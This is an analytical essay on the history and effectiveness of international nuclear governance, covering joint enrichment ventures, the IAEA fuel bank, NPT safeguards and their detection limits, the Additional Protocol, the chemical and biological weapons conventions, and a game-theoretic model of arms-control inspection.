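The centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan came from Urenco's Dutch supply chain. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) dates his access to May 1972, when he joined a laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and he went back many times, with his employers' permission but without clearance. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had them to himself for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of blueprints and the details of nearly 100 suppliers. By April 1978 Pakistan was enriching uranium, and its first working centrifuges were adapted from one of the German designs.

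Dutch intelligence had started watching Khan soon after he took the job. Laufer says American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could see what he did next. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, told much the same story on the radio, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*.

The other partners seem to have learned of the problem late. Urenco's Joint Committee discussed it in June 1979, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1979). In January 1980 a British MP asked the Prime Minister why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain. She replied that she had received a Dutch report in confidence and could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980). The version that the Dutch government later published found no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but considered it plausible that Pakistan had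 benefited through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

Khan went on to supply centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea. Joint ownership made the leak more damaging, because Germany and the Netherlands were sharing their work, which put German designs in a Dutch office where they needed translating. It does not fully explain the leak, since a purely Dutch programme could have hired the same laboratory and engineer. Joint management let the partners watch for misuse of a plant, but it did little to stop someone from copying documents.

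### Eurodif and Iran's stake

Eurodif avoided this danger by not sharing the technology. It had one large plant in southern France, which used gaseous diffusion. This older method pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Each partner paid a share of the cost and could take the same share of the output. Only France knew how to make the barriers, and it ran the plant. The IAEA group considered this a better model than Urenco for preventing the spread of weapons, but expected it to appeal only to countries that wanted fuel and had little interest in the technology.

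Eurodif's partners had to take and pay for their shares whether they needed them or not. Italy had signed up for 23 per cent, then built fewer reactors than it had planned and tried to renegotiate. As partners reduced their commitments, the French share grew and the company became less international. When Eurodif had to replace its diffusion plant with centrifuges, the other shareholders could vote on the general decision but could not examine the secret technology, so they had to trust France's assessment of the risks.

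Iran bought a stake in Eurodif under the Shah in 1975, after Sweden had withdrawn. It held about 10 per cent through a joint company with France, and lent about $1 billion towards the plant. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later wanted its money back and claimed a right to enriched uranium. France refused to deliver any, and the two governments argued over the loan until they settled in 1991. Iran got most of its investment back and kept its indirect shareholding, but it never received any fuel.

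Iranian officials have often cited this as proof that their country needs its own enrichment plants. But Iran had abandoned the reactors that would have used the uranium and had stopped its payments, which weakens their case. The IAEA group treats Iran's difficulty as similar to Italy's. Even so, Iran owned part of a working plant and could not get uranium from it once relations with the host broke down. The group credits Eurodif with giving "irrevocable security of supply" only to its European partners.

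### Why states resisted the 2005 proposals

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, revived the case for joint ownership in 2003. North Korea had just announced it was leaving the NPT, and investigators were uncovering Khan's network. ElBaradei worried that a country could lawfully build an enrichment plant under the treaty, then withdraw and use it to make bombs. In June 2004 he appointed the expert group, led by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, to study what it called multilateral nuclear approaches.

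The group's report, which the IAEA issued as INFCIRC/640 in February 2005, judged each option by whether it would prevent the spread of weapons and whether it would guarantee a supply of fuel. It suggested five approaches:

- long-term commercial contracts with government backing
- supply guarantees from the IAEA, perhaps with a fuel bank
- voluntary conversion of national plants to joint ownership
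- new plants that groups of countries, especially neighbours, would own together
- stronger multilateral control of the whole fuel cycle if nuclear power expanded a great deal

The members did not all agree that these were desirable or feasible. They also recognised that joint ownership of the large plants would not stop a determined government from building a small one in secret. Enough centrifuges to make material for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room.

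Between 1975 and 1987 the IAEA and its members studied regional nuclear fuel centres, international storage of plutonium and guarantees of supply. Most of the studies found the schemes technically sound, but none was adopted, mainly because governments could not agree on what a country should have to promise to take part.

Many countries without enrichment plants resisted, for legal reasons, a rule that only joint plants could enrich uranium. Article IV of the NPT gives members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and these countries had joined the treaty partly in exchange for that right. The IAEA group accepted that a member keeping its other promises could lawfully run any part of the fuel cycle, so such a rule would change the original bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons were already unhappy that the five recognised nuclear powers had done so little to disarm, and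 were unlikely to accept a new restriction unless it applied to everyone. The group thought a universal rule might become possible after further disarmament and a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

Countries also worried about depending on others. Most existing plants were in nuclear-weapon states or in countries outside the NPT, and a supplier could cut off deliveries over a political quarrel unrelated to weapons. A guarantee from the IAEA would have been more reassuring, but a board of 35 governments would have had to approve it. Some countries wanted the prestige and industrial benefits of their own plant. Others objected that a few exporters would keep the profits.

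It was also hard to offer countries much in return, because the nuclear fuel market was working well. Within two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A country with that much choice did not urgently need its own enrichment plant, but it also had little reason to give up its legal rights in exchange for a guarantee of supply. The group concluded that participation would have to be voluntary.

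### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA carried out the least demanding of these ideas, a bank of low-enriched uranium, which its board approved in 2010. The store opened at Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, in 2017, and French and Kazakh suppliers filled it in 2019. Donors gave about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of uranium, stored as uranium hexafluoride and enriched to just under 5 per cent, which is roughly enough for one full load of fuel for a large power reactor. A member state can apply if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy from anyone else. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved safeguards questions before the IAEA's board. It pays the market price in advance, and a company still has to turn the uranium into fuel rods.

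The bank therefore insures only against a short interruption in deliveries. It could not supply several large reactors for long, and the IAEA owns none of the enrichment plants that could replace the uranium it owns. The bank would not help a country such as Iran, whose safeguards record is in dispute, and it does not stop anyone from enriching uranium. The IAEA group had expected that a country receiving such a guarantee would probably have to give up plants of its own. To win the support of developing countries, the board left that condition out and affirmed that members kept all their rights.

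### A consortium with Iran

In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators, with Oman mediating, discussed a consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They could not agree on where to put the plant, because Iran wanted it on Iranian soil and the United States wanted Iran to stop enriching at home. The talks broke off in June, when Israel attacked Iran. Iranian officials raised the idea again in early 2026, shortly before a second war.

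No consortium has come of it, and later negotiations have centred on Iran's existing stock of highly enriched uranium. Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) reports that Iran offered in September 2026 to dilute this material and transfer it to a third party. But RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending it to another country. A deal on the existing stock would not settle who may enrich uranium in future.

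The location was hard to settle because neither European model fits a partnership in which Iran has centrifuges and its Gulf neighbours have none. The IAEA group thought that Urenco's arrangements suited partners that already had the technology, and Eurodif's suited partners that did not. A plant in Iran would give Iran the position France had in Eurodif. Its partners could watch the plant, but Iran would hold the technology and could expel them. If the plant were abroad, Iran would again own shares in a plant that a foreign government could stop it from using.

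### Intelsat and CERN

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a system alone, but it chose to share one through Intelsat, where it was the dominant member. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this choice to the Cold War. American officials wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries. They also wanted to avoid a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which they expected to serve only rich countries. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology.

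The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Members put in capital, and their votes depended on how much international telephone traffic they were likely to send. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at the start. New members together could receive no more than 17 per cent, which guaranteed that the American share would stay above half.

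The United States could block any decision, but the fourteen most important kinds also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not stop them if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

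An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the satellites. Members had free access to the resulting inventions and technical data. The United States kept the rockets to itself. They were more sensitive because similar rockets could carry nuclear warheads. Armed forces also built separate satellites for their classified messages. Members could share the commercial technology because they had left out the most dangerous part.

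American control weakened, as the allies had expected. They had accepted the interim terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and COMSAT had lost its management role by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up regional systems, which soon competed with Intelsat. Fibre-optic cables also competed with it from the 1990s. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support a global public service, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

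CERN had even less sensitive technology to protect. Twelve European governments founded the laboratory in the early 1950s because none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members contribute according to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results. CERN is good evidence that governments can share expensive equipment for decades, but it has never had to decide which members to trust with a weapon.

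### What made joint ownership possible

Shared costs or a larger market gave governments a reason to join all of these ventures except the fuel bank. Security alone was a weaker motive. Neither Urenco nor Eurodif was set up mainly to stop the spread of weapons, and the schemes that were, from the plutonium store of the 1970s to the Iranian consortium, mostly failed. But commercial motives can fade. Eurodif's partners lost interest when they needed less fuel, and Intelsat lost its support when cheaper competitors appeared.

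The founders were also few and on good terms. Urenco's three founders belonged to the same military alliance, and Intelsat began with American allies. The United States kept the early Intelsat negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. Iran's stake in Eurodif shows how much good relations mattered, since a change of government turned Iran from a friendly investor into an adversary within a few years.

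No founder had to reveal an important military secret to a rival. Urenco's partners each had centrifuges before they began sharing, France kept its barriers secret, and the United States kept its rockets. Britain and France also kept their nuclear weapons. Under the 1946 plan, by contrast, two rivals would have had to hand over the mines and plants on which their military power would depend.

None of these bodies had a monopoly over a technology that could make weapons. Intelsat came closest to a worldwide monopoly, carrying nearly all international satellite communications for more than a decade, but it did not control the rockets. Urenco has the exclusive right to commercial centrifuge work in its three founding countries. This transfers control over a technology that can make bomb material, but it binds only those three governments. Urenco supplied nearly 30 per cent of the world enrichment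 market in 2012, according to Hibbs and Rengifo. Russia, the United States, China and others remained free to enrich uranium for themselves.

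## How does control through states work, and how well?

Most enrichment plants and reactors have stayed under national control. Since 1970 governments have relied mainly on the NPT, with IAEA inspections, to keep them from supplying material for bombs. Barnard and his fellow consultants rejected much the same arrangement in 1946. It has worked better than they expected, although inspectors have missed several secret programmes.

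### The terms of the treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, whose first test came later, would have to disarm to join.

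Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from handing nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. It does not limit how many weapons the five states build for themselves.

Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The article does not forbid them to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which is the hardest part of making a bomb.

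To allow checking, Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has volunteered some plants. No member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material involved will be under safeguards. The safeguards duty covers only peaceful activities, which leaves a gap for military uses other than bombs, such as submarine fuel. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA and countries planning nuclear-powered vessels are still discussing how safeguards should apply.

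Article IV recognizes the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which later made countries reluctant to give up national enrichment. It also commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The treaty therefore helps spread the skills and plants that the IAEA has to monitor.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. It sets no deadline, specifies no number of weapons, and gives the IAEA nothing to inspect. Members have long argued about it, most recently at a review conference. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the conference closed without agreement.

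Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it needs nobody's approval. The article also called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue, and in 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

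These terms would be very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the 191 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board at the time. Even if approved, it binds only the countries that ratify it. Later improvements to inspection have come through separate agreements between the IAEA and individual countries.

### How much material, and how soon?

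Safeguards aim for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", according to an article in the IAEA Bulletin. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for a bomb or for a purpose the state will not disclose.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs further processing, the amount must contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from critical masses.

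Some critics think the figures are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* discusses a proposal to cut them about eightfold for materials that a bomb can use directly, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 kilograms of uranium-235. North Korea said it used 2 kilograms of plutonium in its first test, which, if true, supports the critics.

How quickly inspectors need to act depends on how long a country would take to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else prepared would need 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds of either, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

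Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the matching detection goals. Inspectors aim to detect a missing significant quantity within one month if it is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. The goals can be looser in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of secret work. A well-prepared country that took plutonium metal could therefore finish the weapon parts two or three weeks before the one-month deadline. Safeguards give much better warning about ordinary reactor fuel than about material nearly ready for a weapon.

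### How inspectors check a plant

Nuclear safeguards start with the state's own declarations. Plant operators record what nuclear material they hold, receive and send out, and a national office passes the figures to the IAEA. The state must also describe the design of any new plant, starting as soon as it decides to build, so that the agency can plan where to measure.

At intervals, usually once a year, the operator measures everything in the plant. Inspectors then compare the result with the books:

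material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins with 100 kilograms, receives 50, ships 60 and then finds 89, it has 1 kilogram unaccounted for. At most power reactors the difference should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. At plants that handle liquids, gases or powders, the accounts almost never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters.

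A dishonest operator could make the books balance by falsifying the records, putting dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, or borrowing material from another site during an inspection. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements and samples. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record activity between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories check for microscopic particles. If they find even a few particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant that is supposed to make reactor fuel, the operator has to explain them.

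The IAEA relies mostly on equipment to monitor sites because there are too many for inspectors to stay at each one. In 2024 it carried out just over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 sites, an average of between two and three per site. In 2025 it had nearly 1,400 cameras installed, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

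### Ten bombs' worth of doubt

Nuclear material is hardest to account for at large reprocessing plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the IAEA's standard figure for such plants, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not show whether that much plutonium was missing.

A state could take even more than this before inspectors could be confident of detecting the loss. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, and inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in one year out of twenty. They would have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. A real loss would have to be twice that threshold, about 263 kilograms or 33 significant quantities, to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time. If the state took only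 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if it took nothing.

Lyman reports that the physicist Marvin Miller published a very similar figure, 246 kilograms, in 1990 for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. The IAEA set its 1 per cent standard in the 1970s and has not tightened it since.

Actual plants have had large discrepancies. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. The operator thought the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments that measured it were off by about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until an American campaign group made the problem public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced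 the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms.

At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium over several months. The accounting staff were the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, which counts in the method's favour. But they took about eight months to detect a loss of more than twenty significant quantities, even though the operator had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

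Neither case involved a diversion. Both happened in countries that had little reason to hide anything from inspectors, yet the IAEA still waited years for an answer in Japan. An operator hiding a diversion could give the same technical excuses.

### Closing the gap

Balancing the books more often reduces the uncertainty. If the plant in the example balanced them every week for fifty working weeks, each balance would cover only 160 kilograms of plutonium. A 1 per cent error would then be 1.6 kilograms, and inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a sudden loss of about 5.3 kilograms, which is less than one significant quantity. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so for weekly balances the operator has to estimate the material still moving through the pipes, which adds errors. Weekly balances are also worse at detecting gradual diversion than sudden losses.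 A state that took 160 grams a week would have a significant quantity after a year, and no single week's balance would reveal the diversion.

Other measures make it harder to remove the plutonium in the first place. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces how the IAEA developed them. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969, its inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff and copied readings from the operator's instruments. Later they sent samples to the IAEA's own laboratory in Austria.

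At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock. They recorded the readings from 25 tanks and used them to settle discrepancies. To hide a transfer, an operator would have had to falsify many charts consistently. The inspectors also discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, which left out any plutonium in undissolved particles. Inspectors who checked only the final accounts would probably have missed this.

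A thief would therefore have to get past cameras, seals and tank records as well as the accounts. These measures give inspectors other ways to tell a measurement error from a theft, though they do not reduce the 80 kilograms. They work best if the IAEA is involved before construction ends, because staff cannot easily inspect or alter pipes behind heavy shielding once the plant is radioactive.

Lyman doubts that this is enough. The team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho said the safeguards' success depended most on "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator, which a government planning to build a bomb would not provide. The agency also had to share a laboratory at the plant with the operator, which created a risk of tampering. This is a strong objection to relying on safeguards at large plutonium plants in hostile countries, but a weaker one at ordinary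 power stations, where inspectors can count the fuel.

The IAEA's standard uncertainty for enrichment plants is only 0.2 per cent, and the plants normally make uranium that is unsuitable for bombs. Inspectors therefore worry more that the operator will rearrange the centrifuges to enrich further, or that the state will send some uranium to a secret plant.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounts of declared material would not reveal a plant that a state had never declared. Iraq joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been running a large secret weapons programme. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), part of this programme was close to the research sites the IAEA had been visiting. Inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations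 were correct but had done little to find out whether they were complete.

The IAEA began a review in 1993 and found that its existing agreements allowed some of the needed measures, such as collecting environmental samples at the places it already inspected. The other measures required new legal powers, so in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries could choose to accept.

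A country with an Additional Protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. It reports on its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its research on enrichment and reprocessing, even when the research uses no uranium. It also reports exports of specialised equipment and materials, such as very pure graphite for reactors. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can ask to visit other places to settle a question or take samples.

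A secret programme involves many steps, and the wider access gives inspectors a chance to notice any of them. The IAEA's staff map the routes by which a country could get one significant quantity of nuclear material. On one route, workers might take spent fuel from a reactor, separate the plutonium in a declared laboratory without reporting it, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors who missed the hidden site might still find traces of plutonium in the laboratory.

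If the agency evaluates the whole country and finds no sign of diversion or secret activity, it can state that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, a finding it calls the broader conclusion. Its results for 2024 show how much its confidence depends on the agreement each country has accepted.

| Agreement with the IAEA | States in 2024 | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use |
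| Full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| An outdated exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material | 15 | Nothing |
| Safeguards on particular items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items stayed in peaceful use |
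| Voluntary safeguards (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected plants stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

Fewer than half of these countries got the strongest conclusion, but a country can miss it without cheating. The European Union says the IAEA could not reach this broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because wartime conditions kept inspectors from some of its nuclear material, though they found no sign of a weapons programme. In Iran, the agency could not draw any conclusion about material at several sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025.

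The protocol has had some success. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea revealed that its scientists had carried out small, unreported experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium. But Lyman notes that even the IAEA's head of safeguards had conceded that the new powers would not uncover every secret site.

### The record so far

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, along with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 188 that do not. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

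Since the NPT came into force, only India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built their first nuclear weapons. Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, probably built its first before then. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and admitted two years later that it had built them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991, sent them to Russia and joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. Several other countries, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil, considered or began work towards a bomb but stopped before they had one.

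Inspectors have a weaker record of finding members that cheat. They learned the extent of Iraq's programme only after a war. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Iranian exiles exposed Iran's secret plants in 2002. American and British intelligence agencies uncovered Libya's centrifuge programme, which Libya gave up in 2003 after a shipment of parts was seized. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. The inspectors' clearest success was in North Korea, where they discovered in 1992 that the government was hiding some of its past production.

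This list understates what safeguards achieve, because it leaves out countries that did not try. No country is known to have built a bomb with material that was under IAEA safeguards at the time. Iraq, Libya and Syria all chose to build secret plants because inspections had made the easier route, through declared plants, too risky or at least too visible. The secret plants took time and money, and foreign intelligence agencies could discover them.

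### How much of this is due to the treaty?

Nearly every country has joined the NPT, including many that had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. The number of members without nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence of the treaty's effect, and it is more useful to look at the countries that could have built them.

American protection explains some of their restraint. West Germany and Japan had the industry to make nuclear weapons but could rely on the United States to deter an attack. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it was still trying to buy a French reprocessing plant, and it dropped the purchase under American pressure. The United States had to stop Taiwan's weapons work twice, although Taiwan had also accepted the treaty. In both cases American threats seem to have mattered more than the treaty.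 But Sweden, which had no formal ally, also gave up its plans in the 1960s.

Cost is a good explanation for why countries with little industry didn't build nuclear weapons, but Pakistan and North Korea were poor and still built them. Export controls slowed some programmes. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. A. Q. Khan's network later showed that a determined buyer could get around these controls. Export controls also overlap with the NPT, since Article III requires members to attach safeguards to their nuclear exports.

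Argentina and Brazil are the best evidence that countries can forgo nuclear weapons without joining the NPT. They had competing nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian government, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities and to admit IAEA inspectors. Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995, and Brazil not until 1998. Better relations and a change of government came first, and inspection then made each side's promise easier for the other to believe.

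The NPT's main contribution is probably also to reassure countries about their neighbours. A country that would rather not have a bomb, provided its neighbours do without as well, needs some assurance that they will. Safeguards supply part of that assurance, and the treaty gives governments a common standard for deciding when a neighbour's nuclear programme has become a threat. A country that wants a bomb whatever its neighbours do can still stay out, cheat or leave. The assurance matters most for a fairly small group of countries with advanced industries and nervous neighbours. For most others, the treaty probably confirmed a choice they would have made anyway.

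### The chemical and biological treaties

Comparing the NPT with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons helps separate the effects of inspection from those of the NPT's bargain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate but, unlike the NPT, bans the weapons for everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, also bans the weapons for everyone but has no inspectorate.

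The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. Governments modelled the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), on the IAEA. Each member sets up a national authority, an office that collects declarations from chemical companies, passes them to the OPCW and receives its inspectors. Each member must also write the treaty's bans into its criminal law, so that they apply to companies and individuals.

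Routine inspections cover declared weapons sites and a selection of ordinary chemical plants. Industry uses many of the ingredients of chemical weapons in enormous amounts, so the OPCW could not account for every kilogram. The convention instead groups chemicals by how directly they could be used as weapons and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no civilian use, so members may keep only very small amounts. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is also used to make plastics, and factories may produce it in bulk if their state declares them.

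Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory at short notice. The suspected country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. On paper, this power is stronger than any in the NPT. But no member used it in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because demanding an inspection means accusing another country publicly, and the inspectors might find nothing. So nobody knows how well it would work against a country determined to resist.

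The Chemical Weapons Convention's largest achievement is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States eliminated the last of its stock in July 2023. Great powers gave up a whole class of weapons under international supervision, which they have not done with nuclear weapons under the NPT.

The two treaties' different rules are only part of the reason. The United States and Russia could give up chemical weapons at little military cost because they kept nuclear ones. The comparison shows that major powers will admit inspectors to their own weapons sites when they no longer much want the weapons, but not that an equal ban would have persuaded them to give up a weapon they still relied on. The OPCW also did not find or destroy all chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile but kept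 using chemical weapons, and Wasil and colleagues note that it lost some of its membership rights.

Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions better isolates the effect of inspection, because neither lets a privileged group keep the weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention rely on voluntary exchanges of information and on consultation when they suspect a violation. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, signed it, and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The outside world learned the details from defectors. Members later spent several years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

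Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the biological convention. The Soviet case supports this conclusion, since a programme of that size had buildings and staff that inspectors could have visited. But Iraq hid its nuclear programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, so inspectors might also have needed access to undeclared sites to expose the Soviet programme.

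Biological material is also harder to account for than nuclear material. A nuclear inspector looks for kilograms of plutonium or uranium that a state can make only in specialised plants, while a biologist can grow a large quantity of a germ from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. A laboratory could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and grow it again after they left. There is no biological equivalent of a significant quantity, so biological weapons inspectors would have had to judge what a laboratory was for, and measuring what it held would have helped them much less than it helps nuclear inspectors.

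## How much inspection will states accept?

Inspectors would miss far fewer secret programmes if they could go anywhere at any time. Governments almost never allow this, even when they have no forbidden weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain these refusals by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what an enemy needs for an attack. For example, inspectors checking a base for banned missiles can also learn how troops guard it and what other weapons it holds.

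The political scientists Coe and Vaynman start from the cost of arming. Military spending took about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, or $2.7 trillion. Rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome and save much of that money. In most theories, they fail to do this because each fears that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by giving its rival enough access for inspections.

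### The model

In the model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly step such as an attack, sanctions or a military build-up. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret. Under a deal, it gets better offers as long as nobody detects cheating. It has no reason to cheat if

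δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects a round of secret arming, λ is the chance that the round produces the weapons, and k is its cost. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapons than under punishment. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, and so the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of later rounds. The left side is the reward a cheating state risks losing, since the cheating is discovered either when the weapons appear or when monitoring detects a failed attempt. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

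The condition sets a minimum for τ. If spies and satellites can reach that minimum, the monitored state does not have to admit inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman call the result a closed deal. Otherwise the state has to cooperate with the monitoring, which they call an open deal. In an open deal, τ also has a maximum. Above it, the monitoring state would gain more by using what it had learned to attack or out-arm its rival than by keeping the agreement. The rival foresees this and refuses. An open deal is therefore possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

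If inspection revealed cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring state would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Both sides would save money until one of them cheated.

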